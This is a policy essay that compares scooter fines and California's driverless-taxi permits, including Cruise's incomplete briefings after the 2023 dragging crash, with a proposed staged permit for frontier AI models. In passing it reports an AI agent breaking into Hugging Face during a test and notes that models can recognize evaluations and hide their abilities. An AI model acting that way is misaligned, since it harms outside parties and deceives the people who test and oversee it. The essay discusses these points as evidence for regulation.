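The average ride in 2022 lasted about 16 minutes, according to Fehr & Peers. At the typical 2018 price of one dollar plus 15 cents a minute, a ride of that length would bring in $3.40, and the fines would equal 17 percent of Lime's revenue and almost half of Bird's. Prices have risen since 2018, so the true shares were lower, but the fines were still a serious expense in a business with thin margins.

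When Bird left San Francisco in 2023, it complained that the city had the "most onerous regulations" of the hundreds of markets where it operated. The fines may have contributed to its decision, though Bird was in financial trouble everywhere, and leaving a city can be cheaper for a struggling company than making sure its scooters are parked properly.

Fehr & Peers interviewed officials in six other cities and found that most avoided fining companies, partly because they worried that the business might not survive. San Francisco also became more lenient in 2023, when it began to discount fines for companies that respond to badly parked scooters within an average of one to two hours over a two-week period.

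The discount gives a company a good reason to hire people to move scooters. Lime has averaged about 605 parking citations a month since the start of 2024, which would cost roughly $91,000 at the full rate. Halving that number would save about $45,000 a month, enough to pay several workers. Lime employs foot patrols that straighten its scooters. But a company can earn the discount by cleaning up quickly even if just as many riders leave scooters across the sidewalk.

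Riders paid very little. In 2022, Lime was supposed to pass half of each fine on to the rider responsible, but it did so for only 171 of its 5,856 citations. That works out to about a cent per trip. Spin gave riders a warning for the first offense and charged $10 for the second, while Bird charged $20 for the first. By October 2022, Spin had penalized 1,538 riders once and 110 of them a second time. Some riders may have started parking properly, but those who parked badly again also had a good chance of avoiding a penalty.

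Companies have reasons to be lenient with riders. A fined customer may switch to a competitor, and a company often cannot prove who moved a scooter after the ride. During the first pilot, Scoot fined 12 riders $300 each and suspended two, while Skip required so much proof that it had not closed any accounts by March 2019.

Austin relies mostly on fees and impoundment. It charges companies $80 a year for each scooter plus a fee per trip, but these fees are the same whether a scooter is parked neatly or lying across a wheelchair ramp. Field staff can impound a scooter that is an immediate hazard. Otherwise they file a request with the city's service line, which emails the company. The auditors found that this process caused delays. Staff spent only about a tenth of their time on scooters and did not always check whether a company had moved a reported scooter. The police told the auditors that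 they did not have enough officers to look for riding violations.

### Parking, sidewalk riding and injuries

The best evidence that regulation improved parking comes from San Francisco's first pilot. Complaints fell from 821 in May 2018, when the companies had no permits, to 69 in February 2019, according to the SFMTA mid-pilot evaluation. The fleet also shrank, from about 2,500 scooters at its peak in spring 2018 to an average of 617 available on February mornings. The smaller fleet explains much of the drop in complaints but not all of it, because complaints also fell relative to the number of scooters, from about one for every three to one for every nine.

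Fines are unlikely to explain the rest, because the agency issued only 166 parking citations in the pilot's first four and a half months. Complaints and citations dropped around the time the companies added locks. Most people at a public meeting in April 2019 also said parking had improved after the locks arrived.

Complaints per trip were higher in the later period, despite many more fines. The evaluation's figures imply about 122,000 trips from December 2018 through February 2019, when the agency received 213 complaints, or 1.7 per 1,000 trips. From July 2021 through October 2022, the rate was 3.6 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because the first period covers only a winter and complaining had become easier by the second. Still, it suggests that a change to the scooter improved parking more than thousands of citations did.

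These are all before-and-after counts, so they cannot show what would have happened without the permits. The companies might have added locks anyway, or residents might have grown tired of complaining. San Francisco could have produced stronger evidence by requiring locks in some neighborhoods first and comparing them with the others, but it had both companies fit locks to their whole fleets within a few months.

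Fines for sidewalk riding are harder to assess because an investigator has to catch a moving rider. The agency issued 683 citations for it in 2022, about one for every 2,600 rides. Nearly two-thirds were on the Embarcadero, a busy waterfront street, which may reflect where investigators stood as well as where people rode on sidewalks.

Fehr & Peers' conclusion that sidewalk riding was much more common on streets without bike lanes depends on their leaving out citations from the Embarcadero. Of all 683 citations, 501 were on streets with some kind of bicycle route, and only 69 of those 501 were on streets where bicycles share a lane with cars. The consultants had a reason to exclude one unusual street, but the citations alone are weak evidence for building bike lanes. Officials in many of the other cities also told them that safer bike lanes were the best remedy, but this is expert opinion.

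San Francisco has also tried to prevent sidewalk riding with technology. It tested the companies' detection systems three times in 2021 and 2022, found that they were improving, and began requiring them in June 2023. In October 2026, only about 30 percent of Lime's scooters in the city had new cameras meant to deter sidewalk riding, according to Maxwell's *Lime’s AI-Powered Cameras Aim to Keep Scooters Off SF Sidewalks* (2026), and Lime expected to equip the rest by the following year.

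There is even less evidence on injuries. In 2018, police reports of scooter collisions peaked in May, fell after the companies removed their scooters and rose again when the pilot began. This pattern suggests that rental scooters caused some of the injuries, but there were only 31 reports all year, including some about private scooters. It also doesn't show whether enforcement reduced injuries, since collisions fell when the rental scooters were gone.

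The city counted 210 severe injuries involving e-scooters in 2025 and 116 in the first half of 2026, according to agency figures that Maxwell cites. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 10 percent higher than the 2025 total. The count does not separate rental scooters from private ones, and SFMTA reported in July that severe injury collisions were rising across all traffic in the city. Nobody can tell from these figures whether rental scooters became more dangerous or whether fines prevented some injuries.

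*Shared E-Scooter Services and Road Safety* (2023), by Cannon Cloud, Simon Heß and Johannes Kasinger, did have a comparison group, though it examined the arrival of scooters rather than enforcement. Rental scooters reached 93 cities in six European countries at different times, so the researchers compared cities where a service had just started with cities still waiting for one. Accidents with injuries rose by about 8 percent on average after a launch. The increase was largest in cities with few bike lanes, and the researchers found no effect in cities with many. This supports bike lanes better than San Francisco's citations do, although cities with many bike lanes may differ in other ways too.

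### Penalties for AI developers

Outside Europe, fines under the new AI laws are much smaller relative to the companies' revenue. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, or roughly $1.5 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needed to earn it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 40 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 40 minutes, then two hours |
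| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

If parking fines took 17 percent of Lime's revenue, California would have to impose more than 2,000 maximum fines in a year to take the same share of OpenAI's. The bills in Congress would go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, less than 3 percent of OpenAI's daily revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act's fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, would be more than half of that revenue.

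No government appears to have fined a developer under any of the three laws in the table as of early December 2026. They have had little time to do so. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. California's attorney general has had the power since January 2026. That February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation.

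Whether a fine deters a company depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the amount. A company that cares only about money will obey if

chance of a fine × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer with $13 billion in revenue could gain 1 percent of it, or $130 million, by skipping a required test and launching a month early. If it had a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would need to exceed $260 million to deter it. California's maximum fine is $1 million. The EU's would be $390 million, which would be enough unless the chance of getting caught fell below one in three.

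Developers have other reasons to comply. They could lose government contracts, business customers or investors' confidence over a proven violation, and some of their staff care a great deal about safety. In San Francisco, fines large enough to hurt the scooter companies did not visibly improve how people parked, which is a reason not to rely on fines alone. A regulator would probably achieve more by requiring a specific safeguard before launch, as the city did with locks, and fining developers that fail to maintain it.

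A regulator also has to be able to collect its fines. France's data protection authority fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because the company had not complied with the authority's order. Clearview had no office in the European Union, so the authority had little to seize, whereas a city can always impound scooters. The largest AI developers would find it harder to ignore a European fine because they have offices and many paying customers there, but a small foreign developer that releases its model's weights for free might have neither.

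### Why suspending a model costs more

When Spin left San Francisco, its riders could switch to Lime the same day. They could also walk, as a third of riders in the 2023 survey would have done without scooters. A suspension hurts the scooter company a good deal but only inconveniences its customers.

Suspending a frontier model would also hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. A company that builds software on a model writes instructions for that model, tests its answers and often connects the model to company records. An equally capable model may still fail to follow those instructions correctly, or may format answers in a way that breaks the software. Switching models can take minutes for a simple chatbot and months for a system that helps process insurance claims. When Anthropic withdrew its two strongest models in June, customers around the world lost access to them at once, including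 some who were using them to find security flaws.

A regulator is less likely to shut down a model if doing so would harm the developer's customers. A developer whose model runs in thousands of hospitals and banks can therefore be fairly confident that the regulator will not shut it down over a late report. San Francisco had a mild version of this problem because it relied on its scooter companies.

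A regulator can avoid most of that cost with narrower orders:

- stop the developer from accepting new customers
- lower the usage cap
- turn off the ability that caused the problem
- return customers to an earlier version of the model

Barring the developer from taking new customers would barely affect existing customers, but the developer would lose sales to competitors every day. Returning to an earlier version of the model is useful only if the developer has kept that version ready to run and it doesn't have the same fault. Customers would also have to check that their software still worked with it.

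Full suspension would still be necessary if a model were helping people build weapons or acting against its developer's instructions. Even then, the regulator could exempt vetted users, as the government did with Mythos in June. For less urgent breaches, customers would need a notice period. San Francisco's five business days are enough to collect scooters from the sidewalk, but few hospitals could replace and retest a model in that time.

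## Conditional permits for driverless taxis in California

Driverless cars pose a greater danger than scooters because faulty software can kill someone, whereas a badly parked scooter might trip them. California lets a few well-funded companies run driverless taxis in stages, under permits that the state can restrict or suspend. Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, have tested this system the most.

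### Two agencies and several stages

A company needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers, as CPUC explains in a decision on data reporting. The DMV starts companies with tests in which a safety driver can take over, then allows tests with nobody at the wheel, and finally issues a deployment permit for commercial use. The CPUC has four programs of its own, which Inside Global Tech (2022) compares:

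| CPUC program | Safety driver in the car | Fares | Strangers may share a ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | No |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | No |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Yes |

Cruise received the first driverless pilot permit in June 2021 and the first driverless deployment permit a year later, according to CPUC.

The permits also limit where and when the cars may drive. Cruise's first permit for paid driverless rides let it run 30 cars between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet of 300 driverless cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

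The DMV required companies with testing permits to report every crash and every "disengagement" (when a car leaves automated mode), but deployment permits required neither, as SFMTA pointed out. The DMV could therefore lose its main sources of safety data just as a company began carrying paying customers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, filled part of the gap in 2021 by requiring crash reports from every operator of driverless cars. The CPUC collected quarterly trip data, including anonymized pick-up and drop-off locations (CPUC 2020).

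### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and did not detect her underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, gives the fullest account of what followed.

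Police could have impounded the car but let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video, so the company controlled the full record of the crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, including some who were about to brief regulators. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself".

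| Time on October 3 | Who Cruise briefed | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | The part of the video with the dragging did not play, and nobody mentioned it |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV | Cruise probably tried to play the full video, but the connection was poor and nobody mentioned the dragging |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | Cruise did not mention the dragging, and the two sides disagree about whether it offered the video |
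| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transportation, police and fire departments | The video played properly, officials asked about the second movement, and Cruise confirmed it |

The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On October 24, three weeks after the collision, it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) justifies the suspension on the grounds that the cars were unsafe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. To get its permits back, it would have to analyze the cause, show that it had tested a fix and explain why it had not initially shared the complete data. By comparison, Los Angeles took about three months to suspend Jump after the company refused to send scooter trip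 data.

Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service in every city where it operated, and it then recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. Penalties came later:

- In June 2024 the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, its legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that the company withheld information (Claims Journal (2024)).
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report regularly on its fleet, its software updates and its traffic violations.
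- In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

These add up to about $2.1 million, while Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Losing the permits hurt the company far more than either sum. Cruise cut about a quarter of its staff in December 2023 and never restarted its driverless taxis. A year later GM stopped funding the taxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

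The DMV could withdraw a permit quickly once it knew what had happened, but both it and NHTSA depended on Cruise to find out. NHTSA had a copy of the full video within hours, but Cruise's written reports, filed one day and ten days after the crash, both left out the dragging. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video. A regulator that had collected only written reports might have missed the dragging.

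Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's conduct for Cruise and GM. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) noted that the report omits GM's internal discussions. State regulators nevertheless rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist.

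Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo expanded under the same permits. The DMV approved a much larger territory in November 2025, and the CPUC did so in August 2026. The new territory covers the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). By November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week nationwide.

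The company also publishes the most detailed comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these crash rates, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
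|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row means that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's own researchers did the study, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash data come from federally required reports and Waymo publishes a list of the crashes it counted. According to Quartz (2026), the research has also gone through peer review.

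Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes in this comparison because police never hear about an estimated 32 percent of them. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 82 percent lower. Waymo also adjusted the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. Neither adjustment could plausibly account for a gap this large.

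Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The United States has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so at the national rate Waymo's mileage would have produced only about three. The study also excludes freeways, where the company had problems.

### New rules and a freeway ban

California has closed much of the gap in its data since the Cruise case. In November 2024, the CPUC began requiring companies to report any collision to it and to NHTSA at the same time, within one day. Sending the same report to both agencies makes it harder for a company to tell one less than the other. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* adds that companies must report on individual trips that involved a citation or an unplanned stop. In June 2025, NHTSA loosened the federal rules by giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes.

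The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 and adopted them a year later. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- A company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.
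- It must report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, as well as collisions.
- Emergency officials can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates, without suspending the whole permit.

Police could not easily ticket a car without a driver. Since July 2026, they have been able to send the company a traffic violation notice, and the company must respond within 72 hours (Covington, 2026).

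The DMV can learn very little about injury risk from the minimum of 50,000 miles. At the human rate in Waymo's study, a driver would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car as safe as a human would finish the stage without an injury crash about 83 percent of the time, and a car that had injury crashes at ten times the human rate would do so about 15 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that a car beats the human rate, the DMV would need to see about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. For serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles. Testing can expose a car that often makes obvious mistakes, but the DMV has to keep monitoring crashes after it allows commercial service.

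Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into construction zones, which led to a restriction in May and a recall of 3,871 cars in June. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's safety committee had begun reviewing such events on April 20. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until the company shows its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles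 and other road hazards, according to Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, but its taxis kept running on ordinary streets.

Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so they would not have appeared in its crash statistics even if those had covered freeways. The DMV could act on these near misses partly because other people had seen them. A driver had filmed a Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol, and the video spread online.

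### What frontier AI has in common with a driverless taxi

California's permits produced useful evidence largely because crashes are easy to count. A serious crash leaves damaged cars, an injured person and usually a police report, so a company would struggle to hide it. Cruise could not have kept the collision secret, although it left out how its car behaved afterward.

Frontier AI has this advantage only for some harms. When an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim was another company that could discover the intrusion. But someone who loses money to a scam may never learn that a chatbot wrote the message. AI developers often can't count the harm that results from requests, though they can count the requests as easily as Waymo counts miles.

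Waymo's crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers because police and traffic records show how often people crash. A few uses of AI have a similar baseline. A hospital, for example, can compare a model's errors in reading X-rays with those of its radiologists. Nobody keeps comparable records of how often people get bad advice from friends or search engines, so the error rate of a general chatbot is much harder to judge. For help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the relevant baseline is what the attacker could have done without the model. A regulator would have to estimate that from experiments, because ordinary use would not reveal it.

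Driverless taxis also stay within the area their permit allows. The DMV can bar Waymo from freeways, and anyone who sees an empty Waymo car on one can report it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict accounts and block some abilities, but it cannot control where the answers go. An open-weight model has no equivalent of a permitted area once people have downloaded it.

Cars are also expensive and slow to build, which gave California time to learn. More than three years after the CPUC let Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco, the company had only a few thousand taxis. An AI developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, so only a usage cap would give an AI regulator as much time to learn.

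## A trial permit for an AI model, and the objections to it

A usage cap gives a regulator time, but that time is of little use unless everyone knows what the developer must show before the cap rises. The sample permit below lists these requirements for a hypothetical model with strong hacking ability. Hacking is the easiest danger to write into a permit, because testers can check whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw by letting it try. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) uses this point to argue for mandatory review, and notes that experts disagree far more about how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

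### A sample permit

This is only an illustration. It assumes that Congress has passed a permit law and that the developer already holds a longer-lasting permit for the company itself.

1. The permit covers one named model on computers that the developer controls, including use by the developer's own staff. It does not allow release of the weights.
2. Before the trial, independent testers examine the model with its safeguards switched off. The regulator refuses the permit if the model could substantially help someone kill large numbers of people. It must decide within 30 days, after which the developer can ask a court to order a decision.
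3. For the first 60 days, up to 150 organizations may use the model, with up to 50 named users each. An organization may apply if it runs critical infrastructure or maintains widely used software, and meets a published security standard. The regulator publishes the list of those admitted.
4. On day 61 the cap rises to 1,000 organizations, and up to a million members of the public may use a version that refuses to write attacks. This happens only if testers have spent two weeks failing to get a working attack from the public version, the developer has reported every incident on time and fixed the cause, and auditors' usage figures are within 2 percent of the developer's.
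5. Every Monday the developer reports the previous week's organizations, users, requests, blocked requests and closed accounts.
6. Within 24 hours the developer reports any theft of the weights, any attack carried out with the model's help, and any break-in by the model itself, even if nobody was hurt.
7. The regulator assigns the testers and auditors and bills the developer for their work.
8. If the developer breaks a term or an incident reveals a new danger, the regulator can stop new customers from joining, lower the cap or turn off an ability. It can suspend the whole model only to prevent serious harm, and must give written reasons within a day.
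9. The developer, or an organization that was refused access, can appeal to an independent hearing officer, who rules within ten days, and then to a court. Emergency orders stay in force during the appeal.
10. The permit expires after 180 days. The regulator decides on renewal by day 150 or extends the permit once, for up to three months, at the existing cap and with published reasons.

The first stage resembles Anthropic's release of Mythos to about 50 organizations and then about 150 more. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also decided for itself when the public could have a version. On June 2 it wrote that it had not built safeguards robust enough to release such abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. About a week later it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Outsiders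 could not tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had relaxed its standard, and published conditions for release would have let them check.

The government's version was even less open. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. Dean Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration.

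The independent check is more debatable. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The sample permit uses private testers but has the regulator choose them, to keep them independent.

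### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the first 60 days pass without a serious incident. If every use carries the same chance *p* of causing one, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *p* is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used it to warn surgeons about reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the report, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 patients or 12 in 100.

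After a million uses of an AI model without a serious incident, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 per million. At a billion uses a day, that would mean up to 3,000 serious incidents a day. That volume is realistic, since CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the company passed 1 billion active users in July 2026, and one request a day from each would be enough to reach it.

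Scooter complaints were common enough to show up almost immediately. San Francisco received complaints equal to 0.36 percent of trips (SFMTA 2022). At that rate, the city had a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one complaint within 831 trips and could expect about 18 in 5,000 trips. Riders took more than 5,000 trips on an average day.

The table applies the same calculation to the sample permit, assuming that each of the 7,500 permitted users makes 20 requests a day, for a daily total of 150,000.

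| Harm per use | Uses needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Time in the sample trial | Cases per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (scooter complaints) | 831 | 8 minutes | 3.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 20 days | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 5½ years | 10 |

A capped trial reveals common harms quickly but can miss a rare one that would happen ten times a day after a full release. The regulator can ignore a rare harm like a rude answer, but a successful attack on a hospital is the kind of harm a trial most needs to reveal.

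Even these figures are too optimistic, because one person's requests are not independent of each other. If serious misuse depends mainly on who is using the model, the trial has 7,500 observations instead of nine million. Finding no misuse would then be consistent with up to one dangerous user in 2,500, or 400,000 among a billion users. The true share could be higher, because the public, unlike the power companies' staff, is not vetted. Also, if people notice only one incident in ten, a million uses with no known harm are consistent with up to 30 incidents per million.

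The rule of three gives an upper limit, which officials should not mistake for a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using such limits to be cautious can backfire when the limits are used in later decisions. They favor Bayesian methods, which combine the new data with a starting assumption about the rate. If every possible rate is assumed equally likely at the start, the expected rate after a million clean uses is about 1 per million, or 1,000 incidents a day at a billion daily uses. Another common starting assumption gives half that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend basing the assumption on all the available evidence, which for an AI model would include its test results.

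### Getting more from tests

A clean test is strong evidence about common harms but much weaker evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one result should change an official's mind. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, the size of a well-known test set, the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only 23 percent.

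Skilled testers can learn much more from each attempt. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that gets harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones. If it gets no harmful output, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Officials would need about 4,400 prompts without harmful output to learn as much about a harm at the 1-in-1,000 level. The sample permit therefore requires two weeks of attempted attacks before the public gets access. Kaur notes that models can recognize a test and hide their abilities, which would make the result misleading.

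Researchers can also estimate risks somewhat beyond the size of their test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may refuse a question 999 times and answer it the next time. They work in three steps:

1. They estimate the probability *p* that each test question produces the harmful output.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest.
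3. They fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of how rare such a score is, then extend the line to predict the worst question in a much larger set.

The team tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 questions to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten.

Jones and colleagues found that forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many uses as were tested. With a million trial uses, a regulator could forecast up to a billion, which is only one day of the public use imagined above. The method also assumes that later users ask the same kinds of questions as earlier ones, so a regulator could not use security staff's questions to predict what criminals would ask.

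### Weights that anyone can download

The sample permit rules out releasing the weights because most of its terms would stop working once people had their own copies.

A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could run the hosted trial first, but officials would learn little from it about what people might do after removing the safeguards. As Just Security notes, a model's behavior depends on further training and on the systems people connect it to. Testers would have to retrain a copy for hacking, give it attack tools and see what it could do. The regulator would then have to make one permanent decision, because it could not expand access in stages.

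American permits also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a comparable model. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier assumes that open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones and argues that a ban can only delay the problem.

If the gap were about six months, for example, an open model as capable as the one in the sample would appear around the time the 180-day permit expired. Defenders would benefit from having those six months to fix their software. After that, an attacker could use the open model, and a cap on the closed one would mostly restrict honest customers. The regulator should therefore review the cap as soon as a comparable open model appears.

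### Models used only inside the developer

An AI model can do damage before it has any customers, as the July break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test showed. Scooters in a warehouse could not block a sidewalk, so cities had no reason to regulate them there.

A permit for internal use would have to limit how many copies of the model run at once, which outside systems they can reach and what they can do without a person's approval. A cap on customers would have no effect, because there would be none. The developer might also never announce a launch, so the law would need some other event to trigger the permit application.

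Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. The rules might apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research passed a certain amount. Regulators could then look at activities that involve no product, such as how the company protects its research secrets or watches for staff sabotaging its safety systems.

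A model's size is also a poor trigger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Models of this kind do better with more computing power to work through a problem. A developer with spare chips could therefore get more out of a model than a tester with a modest budget, so the regulator should test with at least as much computing power as the developer's staff use.

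Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach fits internal use well, but the sample permit would still need its separate test of each model. Enforcement would depend on inspections and on employees willing to report violations.

### Harm after the trial ends

Fable 5's case shows that a trial can miss a visible problem if the permit doesn't define it as a failure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, the "jailbreak" that alarmed the government was a request to fix some code. Fable then found weaknesses that older public models could also easily find. Security staff make such requests all the time, so a trial with vetted organizations would have produced the same behavior within hours, but nobody would have recorded it as a failure without such a definition.

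Other harms appear because the model's surroundings change. Customers may connect it to bank accounts or industrial machinery months after the trial. The developer should therefore have to keep reporting for as long as it offers the model, even if the regulator removes the cap.

Drug regulation shows why those later reports should be read with caution. When a side effect first appears after a drug goes on sale, companies are officially advised not to estimate its frequency from voluntary reports, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. They instead apply the rule of three to the number of patients studied, which can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. An AI regulator would have the same trouble with voluntary reports and should treat a low count as weak evidence of safety.

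Revoking a permit also prevents only future harm. It does not recover stolen weights or attack tools that people have already copied. The regulator has to prevent this kind of damage through its decisions before the trial and before each increase in the cap.

### Incumbents and favoritism

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that government review could become "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate." He also argues that models seem to get better at finding software flaws gradually, so any one release may add less risk than the government assumes. Khan sees a similar problem in OpenAI's June proposal for mandatory evaluations and audits, which she compares to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier.

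The cost of the tests should not be decisive. Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, so a $5 million review would add only 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million project. Delay is a greater danger, because a startup with one product loses more from a 60-day wait than Google does. The regulator could skip the 60-day stage for any model that is no better at hacking than models already open to the public. That would also answer Stout's point about gradual progress, since most new entrants start by catching up.

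Adam Conner, of the Center for American Progress, worries about favoritism. Under the administration's secret framework, he writes, officials could hypothetically give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June shutdown the work of "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason", but agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

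The sample permit addresses Conner's examples. The Democrats could read the admission rules, see who had been admitted and appeal. Neither party's committee would qualify unless it ran critical infrastructure or maintained widely used software.

A trial permit is harder to defend against an objection from Turner Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) predicts that any such checkpoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power", whoever sets it up. His example is China, where internet companies began registering their algorithms in 2022. A year later, public AI services also had to pass a security assessment. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model followed "core socialist values".

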